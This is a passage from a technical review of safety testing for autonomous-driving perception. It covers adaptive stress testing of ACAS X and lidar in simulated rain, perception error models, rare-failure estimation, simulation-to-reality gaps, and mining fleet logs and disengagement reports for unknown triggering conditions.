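Another approach uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that this was more efficient than tree search and that the failures it found were more likely to occur. Both approaches benefit from a good miss distance, which can be hard to define. Without one, a solver rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only harmless ones. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, used an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance. It found failures in a pedestrian-crossing scenario that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

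The method also works on software that engineers cannot inspect. Lee and colleagues used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They had only the compiled program. Their solver chooses the starting numbers, or seeds, for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so developers can replay a failure after changing the software. A carmaker could test a supplier's perception software this way.

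#### Results on aircraft

Lee and colleagues used a tree search to look for near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the tree search found 25 near mid-air collisions. Some of these exposed a real design problem in which all three aircraft received conflicting instructions from one another and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

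Other failures remained contrived. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. The model overestimated how likely this was because it left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. The search ranks failures by the probabilities it is given, so a poor model of the surroundings produces a misleading ranking.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel and searched for cases in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 encounters they kept 27,000 flight paths. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these, and a search in the other direction found 39 in which only TCAS failed. A team that has retrained a perception network could use the same comparison to look for situations that the old version handled but the new one does not.

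### Lidar in simulated rain

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied adaptive stress testing to perception. They took 123 clear-weather recordings from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and added artificial rain to the lidar data. Their rain model removes some points, shifts others and adds false reflections from drops. The solver chose a rain rate and a random seed at each step. The altered data then passed through a detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go.

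A tracking failure occurred if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure occurred if the five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

| Failures sought | Rain (mm per hour) | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, adaptive search |
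|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | 20 to 40 | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| Tracking or prediction | 5 to 15 | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| Prediction only | 5 to 15 | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Both searches had the same number of attempts, but the adaptive one took 90 minutes per scene instead of 60, so part of its advantage came from extra computing time. The percentages are the share of scenes in which the solver succeeded at least once in up to 2,000 attempts, so they are not failure rates for driving in rain.

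They also compared the method with an adversarial attack that removes the lidar points most important to the detector. The attack caused failures in 69.1% of scenes, but rain would be unlikely to cause failures in the same way. In a separate demonstration on one turning car, the attack removed 112 points over several frames. Adaptive stress testing removed 15 points in a single frame, which rotated the car's detected heading by almost 180 degrees and led the system to predict that the car would drive the opposite way.

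The reported size of the disturbances is harder to interpret. In heavy rain, the adaptive search removed an average of 0.04% of the lidar points on the affected vehicle, which is less than one point on a car with a few hundred. Either most failures came from shifted points and false reflections, or the reported unit is wrong.

In one of the rain scenes, a car beside the test vehicle drove straight ahead, but the system predicted that it would cut in. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this error could cause needless braking. Their experiment used a recording, which does not change when the test vehicle brakes, so it could not confirm this. The rain is therefore only a potential triggering condition until testers connect the perception system to a simulated car that responds to its output.

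### Perception error models

Once the simulated car can respond, the simulator has to create new sensor data at every step. It can render camera images and lidar points and pass them to the real network, but Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that rendering and processing images makes a simulation take about ten times as much computation. The network may also make different errors on rendered images than on real ones.

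A perception error model avoids rendering. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as a function that takes the true list of objects and returns a list like the one that the sensors and networks would have produced:

perceived objects = true objects + error

To model perception errors, researchers ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and subdivided each zone by four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated how often a detected object stays detected, how often a missed object stays missed, and how far off the reported positions are. Where a zone contained little data, they also used data from neighbouring zones.

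Using the previous state makes the simulated misses cluster in time, as real ones do. Suppose a detected vehicle has a 2% chance of being missed in the next frame, and a missed vehicle has a 90% chance of being missed again. The model misses the vehicle in one frame out of six, and 28% of its gaps last at least 13 frames. If misses were independent at the same overall rate, only about one gap in two billion would last that long. However, nuScenes has labels only every half second, so it provides little evidence about shorter gaps.

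Piazzoni and colleagues built models for a front camera, a lidar, and a combination of camera, lidar and radar. They ran each 500 times in three scenarios and counted how often the car came within a metre of the other road user.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The car follows a slow vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
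| Both at once | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did, but its position errors were so large that the car did not recognise the coming collision. Comparing only detection rates would have missed this difference. With the camera, the combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian-only scenario, because the car drove more slowly behind another vehicle. These results apply to a hypothetical car that combines Apollo's software with the sensors used for nuScenes, so they are weak evidence about cameras in general.

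*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that such models of lidar detectors reduced computation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, while the simulated car's behaviour stayed accurate on planning metrics. But an error model can reproduce only the influences recorded in its data. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model uses an obstacle's type, position, rotation and occlusion, but not the weather or the time of day. It would give a stopped vehicle the same chance of detection under cloud as against a low sun, so a search that used it could not find the glare problem.

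Many error models also start from the objects that are really there, so they cannot add phantom ones. Nascimento and colleagues point out this limitation in the definition by Piazzoni and colleagues, and Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge it in their own. Searching for needless braking requires a model that can produce false positives. Even a model with realistic error rates may not make the car behave as it would with the real perception system, and Piazzoni and colleagues note that checking this properly requires physical tests.

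### Estimating rare failures

The most likely failure may still be extremely rare, and a search does not estimate the total probability of failure. Random simulation can estimate this total but needs too many runs. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 1% would take ten billion simulations.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The earlier detector misses 10% of frames independently, so the probability that it misses 13 in a row is 10⁻¹³. If engineers raise the miss rate to 90%, about a quarter of the runs contain only misses. Each of those runs counts as (0.1 / 0.9)¹³ of a crash instead of one. The average over all the runs is again 10⁻¹³, and a few hundred simulations are enough to estimate it.

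It is difficult to change a simulation so that failures become common but remain plausible. Innes and Ramamoorthy had a program learn how to do this for a car that is following another at 70 km/h when the car ahead stops abruptly. An error model fitted to a camera detector simulated the missed detections. After each of ten rounds of 100 simulations, the program adjusted the detection probability towards the values that had produced the most dangerous runs. It learned to leave the probability almost unchanged at a safe distance and to lower it as the cars came close.

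| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Fixed 50% detection | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned detection probability | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed rate caused the most crashes but gave a useless estimate, because nearly all those crashes involved sequences of misses that would almost never occur. Many simulated crashes are therefore not evidence of a good estimate. The learned method's standard error is 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even its estimate is rough, and nobody can run enough random simulations to check it.

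The estimate also describes the error model rather than a real car. It multiplies a separate probability for each time step, which assumes that misses are independent given the obstacle's type, position and visibility. If glare hid the car ahead throughout one approach in a million, the true crash probability would be at least 200 million times the estimate.

### Scenarios written by language models

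The methods described so far vary parameters that an engineer has already defined. A language model can also propose scenarios from a written description of the system and its ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one model to write scenarios and another to criticise them, so that the first can revise each scenario before it runs in a simulator. If the system performs badly, the program prompts the first model for a similar scenario. Otherwise, it gives the model descriptions of recent scenarios and prompts it for a different one. Both models are small enough to run on a laptop.

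Hodge and colleagues tested a small simulated robot, equipped with a seven-beam lidar, that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 layouts from the language models with two sets of 512 random layouts and ran each layout 50 times. The robot completed 82.0% of runs in one random set and 79.6% in the other. It completed fewer runs in the language models' layouts and collided more often.

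This gain may come partly from crowding, because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. The random layouts had a minimum of either one or five obstacles and a maximum of ten, with one to 20 tiles. A fairer baseline would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random, which would show whether the models had found difficult arrangements or only crowded ones. The random layouts also covered the arena more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

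The written descriptions are a more convincing advantage. Each layout comes with a phrase such as "dense cluster of obstacles near the agent's starting point", which an analyst can enter in a worksheet as a potential triggering condition. The analyst still needs to check the description, because the model writes it before the simulation and it may omit the cause of the failure.

### Repeated failures and empty searches

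Two of the three worst layouts in that experiment were versions of the same cluster of obstacles. Searches often find variants of the same failure because they return to conditions that have already produced one. The 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed came from just ten starting situations. Teams should therefore group failures by cause before counting them. They can then exclude a known cause from the next search, or fix it and search again.

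A search also covers only the parameters it varies. In the low-sun search, the car passed the test with the sun at 5° despite nine missed frames. On a wet road, where the car can tolerate only six missed frames, the same nine would end in a collision. A program that varies the sun but not the road surface cannot find this collision, however many runs it makes. It also cannot find a problem with a car on a trailer if the simulator has no model of a car on a trailer.

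If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe within the chosen parameters, or the solver may have missed a failure. Lee and colleagues could not tell which for the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found none. Formal verification can prove that a model contains no failure, but engineers usually have to simplify the system so much that the proof no longer covers the real software. A more practical check is to plant a known weakness, as Plumb and colleagues did for slice searches. For example, a team could run the search on a detector that fails at one sun angle and see whether the search finds that failure.

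## Whether simulated perception failures match real ones

When a simulated search finds that the car fails with the sun 3° above the horizon, the team must still check whether a real camera and network would fail there too. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the simulation-to-reality gap. They can measure it in the appearance of the sensor data, the network's errors on those data, or the vehicle's resulting behaviour. Even when simulated data look realistic, the network may make different errors on them than it would on real data.

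When a simulator is used to study triggering conditions, it matters most that the network makes the same errors as it would on the road. A rendered low sun may look realistic to a person but leave a stopped vehicle with slightly more contrast than a real camera would record. The network then detects the vehicle in simulation, and the team never learns of the problem. Matching vehicle behaviour can also hide a difference in the network's errors. Suppose a car can still stop in time if the network misses the stopped vehicle for up to 12 frames. If the network misses it for three frames in the simulator and eight on the road, the car stops both times, but its margin is nine frames in the simulator and only four on the road.

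Appearance is the easiest of these to score. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the visual style of whole data sets, and its scores agree with human judgement. But a change too small for an image metric to detect can still alter a network's output, as Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Fidelity*.

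Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, trained ten image generators to re-create recorded street scenes, with conventional renderings of the same scenes as targets. The generator whose pictures came closest to these targets did worst on drivable road. The areas that a network marked as drivable in the real and generated pictures overlapped by only 38%, compared with 58% for the generator with the largest pixel errors. On steering, the three generators with the poorest pictures also did worst, so appearance is relevant, but assessing it cannot replace testing the network.

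### Comparing errors object by object

To compare errors, engineers record a real drive and re-create it in simulation, with every road user and the camera in the same positions. They run the same network on both versions and match the results for each object. If the drive contains 100 vehicles and the network finds 90 in each version, recall is 90% both times.

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
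|---|---|---|
| **Detected on the road** | 81 | 9 |
| **Missed on the road** | 9 | 1 |

The two versions agree on 82 vehicles out of 100. That sounds good, but two unrelated detectors that each missed a random tenth of the vehicles would agree equally often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

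Kappa here is (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18, or zero. If eight of the ten misses had fallen on the same vehicles in both versions, agreement would be 96% and kappa 0.78, while recall would still be 90% in each.

The simulation in the table reproduces only one of the ten real misses. If the real misses are vehicles against a low sun but the simulated misses are distant dark cars, the team will collect pictures of dark cars and won't fix the glare problem.

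The comparison should also include duration. Without it, a vehicle that the network misses for 5 frames in the simulator and 15 on the road counts as a shared miss, even if only the longer miss causes a crash. Two real drives through the same scene will differ a little, so testers should repeat the real drive and treat the agreement between real runs as the best a simulator can achieve.

### Cameras and lidar in re-created scenes

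In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) built a scenario on a proving ground and re-created it in two simulators. They ran a series-production detector on the real and simulated video for daylight, darkness, fog and rain.

*Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Reway, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) compares how well a network marks free road in simulation and in reality. The real tests used a stationary car with a dummy cyclist in front of it and a dummy car in the opposite lane, in a hall with controllable lighting and artificial fog that cut visibility to 20 metres. The share of free road that the network marked correctly differed between simulation and reality by 5.9% in daylight, 8.6% in darkness and 335% in fog. The published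 description does not make clear which fog result was higher, but one was more than four times the other. The simulator's fog model lacked the physical parameters that define real fog.

Reway and colleagues consider the simulation good enough for daylight and darkness, but their example pictures are less reassuring. In daylight, the network recognised the real dummy cyclist but missed the simulated one, and it reported a ghost vehicle at the simulated kerb. In darkness, it also missed the simulated cyclist. Missing a cyclist barely changes an average over road pixels.

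In later work, Reway compared proving-ground drives with laboratory tests on camera and radar in daylight, darkness and rain. The simulated results were mostly worse than the real ones. The gap was smaller when the laboratory tests stimulated the physical sensors than when they fed data directly into the electronics behind them. Reway concludes that daylight tests may move to simulation, while bad weather still requires real drives or better weather models. A simulator that gives worse results than real drives on average can still miss a particular failure, so the average gap is not enough reason to trust a simulated pass.

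For lidar, much of the reported gap between simulated and real performance can come from comparing different scenes. In one earlier experiment, detectors trained in the CARLA simulator reached a mean average precision of up to 87% on CARLA data, but at best 19% on recordings of real streets. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) removed this difference in scenes in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* by recording driverless race cars in Las Vegas and replaying the same runs in a simulator using the cars' GPS tracks. Detectors trained on the simulated data still had about 14% lower average precision than those trained on the real data. Adding simple noise to the simulated points narrowed the gap. Removing points to imitate physical losses made no difference, although the simulated scans contained about 8% more points than the real ones.

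That experiment covers one type of car on one oval track, and it tests simulation as a source of training data. A test team instead feeds simulated data to a network trained on real data. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) measures the gap both in the radar data and after perception has processed them.

### Virtual and physical cars

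In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and room. Three kinds of network steered the car while software disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and frost, each at five strengths. Of the 285 combinations, 58% had equally severe outcomes in both settings, 27% were worse on the real track and 15% were worse in simulation.

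Their tables also show that, of the 86 combinations the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 (29%) on the real track. It also failed there on about nine in ten of the combinations it had failed in simulation, but this is only modestly above its 72% real-track failure rate across all combinations.

Stocco and colleagues could catch most of the false passes by physically repeating only the simulated passes in which the network had been unusually uncertain. This halved the number of physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. They report 5% missed severe failures, but that percentage is of all 86 combinations. The four they missed were 19% of the severe failures.

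The fog in this experiment was an image filter in both settings, so the results do not show whether simulated fog resembles real fog. Stocco and colleagues also trained separate networks for the real and virtual cars, so some of the disagreement may come from the training. Deliberate attacks on the images never did more harm on the real track than in simulation, and in 44% of cases they did less.

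Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, kept the driving software the same and added two intermediate kinds of test. In one, a small real car drives but receives simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, software inserts virtual objects into the real sensor data. Of the two driving systems, one finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them, and the other is a single network that steers from camera images.

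| Failed runs | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The same camera network failed only in simulation in one room and only in reality in the other, so no fixed correction for simulation predicting too few or too many failures would have helped. Near the bend, the network also failed when a real car received the simulated images, which suggests that the images caused the failure rather than the simulated car's motion.

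Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true obstacle positions in place of its own perception. The failures disappeared on the real track, and the average difference between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Perception therefore probably caused the real failures, although with eight runs each, a split of four failures to none would arise by chance about one time in 13.

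Mixed reality did best here, but it would work poorly for the low-sun case because the software pastes the virtual object over the camera image. A virtual stopped vehicle would therefore appear in front of the glare that should hide it, and the network might detect it easily.

### Rendered, reconstructed and generated scenes

Simulators such as CARLA render images from hand-built models of roads, vehicles and light. Engineers can place the sun exactly 3° above the horizon, but the effect on the network depends on how well the simulator models the lens, exposure control and surfaces. According to *REAP* (2026), the hand-built objects also leave a noticeable visual gap between simulated and real images.

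Newer simulators reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until their image from each recorded position matches the recording. It can then render the scene from nearby positions, as if the car had taken a slightly different path.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) tests its simulator on UniAD, a driving network that plans a path from camera images. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 metres on DecoupleGS images and 0.94 to 1.15 metres on images from three competing simulators. Its smallest time to collision was 3.5 seconds on real images, 3.3 on DecoupleGS images and 2.4 to 2.9 on the others. These figures are averages reported by the simulator's own developers. The extra 0.06 metres could mean a negligible difference in every scene or an extra 6 metres of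 error in one scene out of a hundred.

Reconstruction also keeps the light and weather of the original drive. A recording made at noon contains no low sun, so anyone who adds it has to model the glare by hand. Raindrops on the lens move with the car, and spray changes from moment to moment, so neither fits a method that reconstructs a stable scene from many images.

*Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2024), which studies an earlier reconstruction method, narrows the gap between simulated and real results by training the perception network on images with distortions like those in the reconstructions. This did not harm the network's performance on real images. But simulated tests of the retrained network do not apply to the original.

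Generative simulators learn from recordings how driving scenes look. A world model, for example, predicts the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It can produce weather that nobody recorded at that place, but the result may not obey optics. Safaei and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that image-translation software, which makes rendered pictures look real, can even remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. If the perception network then correctly reports no pedestrian, the test wrongly counts that as a failure.

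In their 2026 study of generated images, Safaei and colleagues also looked for cases in which a network gives similar outputs for a real image and a generated one but uses different evidence. For each image, a program searches for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and maps where the change falls. If the map for the real image highlights lane markings and the map for the generated one highlights the sky, the network has probably used different evidence. They flagged 426 of 2,880 comparisons, or 15%, as relatively similar in appearance and output but relatively different in evidence.

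The flags depend on ranking the comparisons against one another, so 15% is not the share of unsafe tests. A network might still pass in simulation by using a crisp shadow under the stopped vehicle's bumper that real glare would wash out. Correcting the generators is harder than detecting the problem. Safaei and colleagues reported in 2025 that adjusting a generator's settings made the evidence more similar, but when they retrained whole generators for the 2026 study, they found no significant improvement.

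### When a simulated result counts as evidence

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum for international vehicle rules, has guidelines for validating automated driving that include assessing the credibility of simulations. A manufacturer has to show what its simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The evidence includes the origin of the input data, the known limits, software checks and comparisons with physical tests. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests.

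The words "for the scenario concerned" matter for perception because, in the free-road experiment, validation in daylight would not have revealed the mismatch in fog. Comparing vehicle paths is also too coarse, since a car can follow the same path in simulation and in reality even if its missed detections differ. A team that relies on simulated images should therefore also check whether simulated and real errors match, object by object, in each condition it wants to test.

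A failure in simulation, like one on generated images, is a reason to record or stage the same situation in the real world. If the network also fails in the real situation, the simulator has saved the team a long search, even if most of the other failures found in simulation do not occur in reality.

A simulated pass needs stronger support than a simulated failure because engineers usually stop investigating after a pass. They can check the simulator by re-creating failures that have already happened on the road, excluding any used to tune it, and counting how many recur. If 18 of 20 known glare failures recur, the team can be 95% confident that the simulator reproduces at least 72% of failures of that kind. That could justify using it to choose between two versions of a network, but a pass would not prove that the car is safe in glare.

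Simulation is easier to defend when it starts from perception's output instead of simulated images. Given the true obstacle positions, the small car drove almost the same path in simulation as in reality. A team can therefore replace simulated images of glare with a perception error model if it has enough recordings of cars driving into the sun to build one.

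## Finding unknown triggering conditions in fleet data

Cars in everyday use cover far more road than a test programme, and they meet conditions that nobody thought to simulate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) gives an economic reason to keep looking for such conditions after release. If there are very many kinds of triggering event and most are very rare, a developer may not be able to afford to find enough of them beforehand. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 divides this later work into topics to observe in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving the issues found.

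### From a recording to the hazard record

Eight cameras that each take ten images a second, at 300 kilobytes per image, produce about 86 gigabytes an hour. A car cannot upload all of this, so its software keeps the most recent seconds in memory and saves them only when a trigger fires. For example, if a driver brakes hard for a stopped vehicle that is missing from the network's object list, the software saves the 20 seconds around the braking, and the car uploads them later.

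Software groups similar clips, and engineers review the groups. An engineer notices that a dozen clips show a stopped vehicle against a low sun and enters this in the worksheet as a potential triggering condition. The team then searches its stored recordings for other drives into a low sun, including those where nothing went wrong. It needs these uneventful drives to estimate how often the network misses vehicles in glare.

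Annotators label the new clips, and the team keeps some of them out of training for testing. After retraining, it tests the network on whole approaches in glare and repeats the older tests to check whether performance has dropped elsewhere. It then updates the hazard record with the condition, its frequency and the new test results, and checks whether the risk estimate made at release still holds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe feeding issues found in operation back into the SOTIF process, so a condition found in the fleet goes through the same analysis as one identified in a workshop. If retraining takes months, the manufacturer may have to restrict the function in the meantime.

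### What each trigger catches and misses

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takeover | Late or missing braking | Failures the driver does not notice |
| Hard braking | Braking for a phantom object, or braking late | A missed object that the car passes without braking |
| Disagreement between sensors | A vehicle in glare that only the radar detects | Conditions that degrade both sensors, such as heavy rain |
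| Disagreement between frames | Detections that flicker or start late | An object that perception never detects |
| Disagreement between a live and a silent model | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both make |
| High uncertainty | Doubtful detections | Confident errors, and objects with no detection at all |
| Text or image query | More cases of a known condition | Conditions nobody has thought to search for |

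A silent model runs in the car on live sensor data but does not control the driving. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar setup in a simulator. A script drove the car while three driving systems, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, processed the same traffic in separate runs. Apollo detected one cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto had tracked the same cyclist from further back. A trigger that compared the two systems' detections would have saved this recording.

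Such a trigger can also produce many useless recordings. Of the 23 missed objects in the experiment, 17 were openpilot's and only two were Apollo's. The test was at an urban crossroads, and openpilot is a motorway system. A developer who used it to check Apollo would mostly collect openpilot's errors. A silent model that closely resembles the live one would trigger too few recordings, because the two will tend to miss the same objects.

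### Failures that leave no signal

Suppose a vehicle is parked partly in the lane against a low sun. Both the live network and the silent one miss it, and the dazzled driver passes 30 centimetres away without noticing it or braking. There is no flickering detection or uncertainty score, because neither network detected the vehicle. So the car overwrites the recording, although the team would have learned more from it than from most clips it receives.

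If the recording is kept for some other reason, later frames may reveal the miss. The network may miss a vehicle at 40 metres but detect it at 10, and software can then track it backwards through the recording and count the missed frames. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses backward tracking to recover the early parts of tracks. This works only if perception detects the object in at least one frame.

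To find objects that perception never detects, the team needs people to review clips uploaded at random. If one clip in 100,000 contains such a failure, reviewers who watch 10,000 random clips have less than a 10% chance of finding one. Random uploads are still useful because they are the only recordings in the collection that do not depend on a trigger.

### Rare objects and hard objects

Labelling everything that a fleet uploads would cost too much, so developers have to choose which data to label. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. A rare object is one that the detector has seen few examples of in training. A hard object, such as a distant car with only a few lidar points on it, remains ambiguous however many examples the detector has seen.

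The researchers, who work at Waymo, trained a lidar detector on 10% of the company's public data set and treated the rest as unlabelled. For each object it detects, the detector computes a set of features. A second model, called a normalizing flow, learns how probable each combination of features is, which gives a score:

rareness = −log p(features)

Annotators label each of the highest-scoring objects through its whole track, meaning every frame in which it appears, because this is cheaper than working frame by frame. A more powerful offline model labels everything else.

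Jiang and colleagues also tried ranking objects by how much five detectors disagreed about them. Both methods could filter out hard objects, defined as those at least 50 metres away or with no more than 200 lidar points. Each method selected 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining. The researchers used the share of vehicles longer than 7 metres as a rough measure of how many rare objects a method had found.

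| Selection method | Large vehicles among selected tracks |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Rareness score | 30.6% |
| Rareness score, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

With the last method and the offline model's labels, average precision for large vehicles rose from 43.6% to 57.1%. A detector trained on human labels for everything reached 60.2%, and doubling the selection to 6% of tracks matched that.

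In a comparison without the stronger offline model, Jiang and colleagues used the true labels to select tracks where the detector's output was wrong or uncertain. This method reached 34.1% for large vehicles, compared with 48.3% for the rareness score, because many of the errors involved objects that were hard to detect.

A safety team cannot discard hard objects so easily, because a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 100 km/h needs 64 metres to stop. The 50-metre filter would remove objects the car has to detect. If more examples will not help, the team needs a lower speed limit or another sensor, and the condition still belongs in the hazard record.

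Both methods also rank only objects that a detector has found. If all five detectors miss an object, they do not disagree, so the object is not sent to an annotator.

*VLMine* (2024), which uses the same experimental set-up, points out that length is a crude measure of rarity. Its method uses a vision-language model to describe each scene in keywords, then selects scenes with uncommon keywords. This could help find a car on a trailer, which a length measure could miss because it may be an ordinary size.

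### How Waymo filters its logs

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E* how Waymo selected recordings for a public data set of rare situations. In a case study, they started with logs covering 6,391,012 miles. They wrote criteria for categories such as construction, cut-ins and debris, and applied them using automatic labels for objects, their tracks and their predicted movements. They also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for particular rare objects. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then judged about 30% of these to be rare, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance.

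The 30% is the share of selected miles that were useful, and it doesn't show how many useful miles the search missed. If one in 10,000 of the rejected miles also contained a rare situation, the search would have missed about 640 such miles, compared with about 2,070 that it found. At that rate, reviewers would have to watch about 30,000 randomly chosen rejected miles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

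The criteria also depend on perception. Software cannot select a recording for "debris in the car's path" if the automatic labels contain no debris, although a separate image search might find it. For each clip in the data set, annotators mark the critical moment at a frame where the car has already begun to react. This suits Xu and colleagues, who study planning, but a car does not react to an object it has missed completely, so there is no such frame to mark.

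### Searching logs in plain language

Once engineers have named a condition, they want more examples of it. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tests programs that search for such examples, using 10,000 text queries over 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving data set. The program has to decide whether the described event occurs in a recording and, if so, identify when it occurs and which road users are involved. The main score, from 0 to 100, combines these tasks.

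The paper's own method, RefProg, uses a language model to translate the query into a short program made of 28 basic functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The program then runs on tracks extracted by perception software. RefProg scored 50.1 with these tracks and 64.8 with the true ones, so perception errors explain only part of the shortfall. Because none of its functions covered weather or lighting, it failed on queries about them and would have failed on a search for vehicles against a low sun.

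Cao and colleagues added functions that query an image-processing model about weather, road surface and occlusion. These functions, together with others less sensitive to noisy tracks, raised their score on the validation recordings from 24.0 to 31.5, the largest gain from any of their changes.

These scores are not comparable with those from 2025. For the 2026 contest, the organisers increased the number of annotated visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both matching and non-matching recordings, according to the project's *RefAV* repository. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists a winning score of 38.5, compared with 26.3 for RefProg and 23.3 for SM-Agent, which *SMc2f* (2026) names as the 2025 winner. SM-Agent beat RefProg by about three points in 2025 but trailed it by about three in 2026, so a small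 lead on one set of queries may be a poor guide to results on the next.

A safety team cares more about whether a search finds the right recordings. The contest measures this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of matching recordings found and the share of non-matching ones rejected. The highest score among the leading teams was about 81%. If one recording in 1,000 shows the condition, a search that gets 80% on both counts would return 800 correct recordings and almost 200,000 wrong ones from a million. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, with about 2,000 queries and more than 600 videos, instead scores how many of the top-ranked results are relevant, which better suits an engineer who has time to watch only the first 50.

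Deng and colleagues reduce wrong results by discarding any that a second image model does not confirm. In low sun, this step could discard the missed vehicles that engineers are looking for, because they are barely visible. Engineers should therefore search for the condition, such as driving towards a low sun, and leave the vehicle out of the query. They can then look for the vehicle using lidar or later frames.

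### Disengagement reports

The main public record of takeovers comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which publishes companies' reports of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a test car's driver or software ends automated driving. Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults.

Because the reports were often ambiguous, the researchers also watched just over ten hours of road-test footage, in 32 videos, and compared the road with the display inside the car. They found 71 scenarios with an output insufficiency and judged 62 of them (87%) to be safety-critical. From this material they compiled 16 types of output insufficiency, including missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly identified drivable space. Another is wrong weather classification, which could lead a car to keep relying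 on its camera in unsuitable light.

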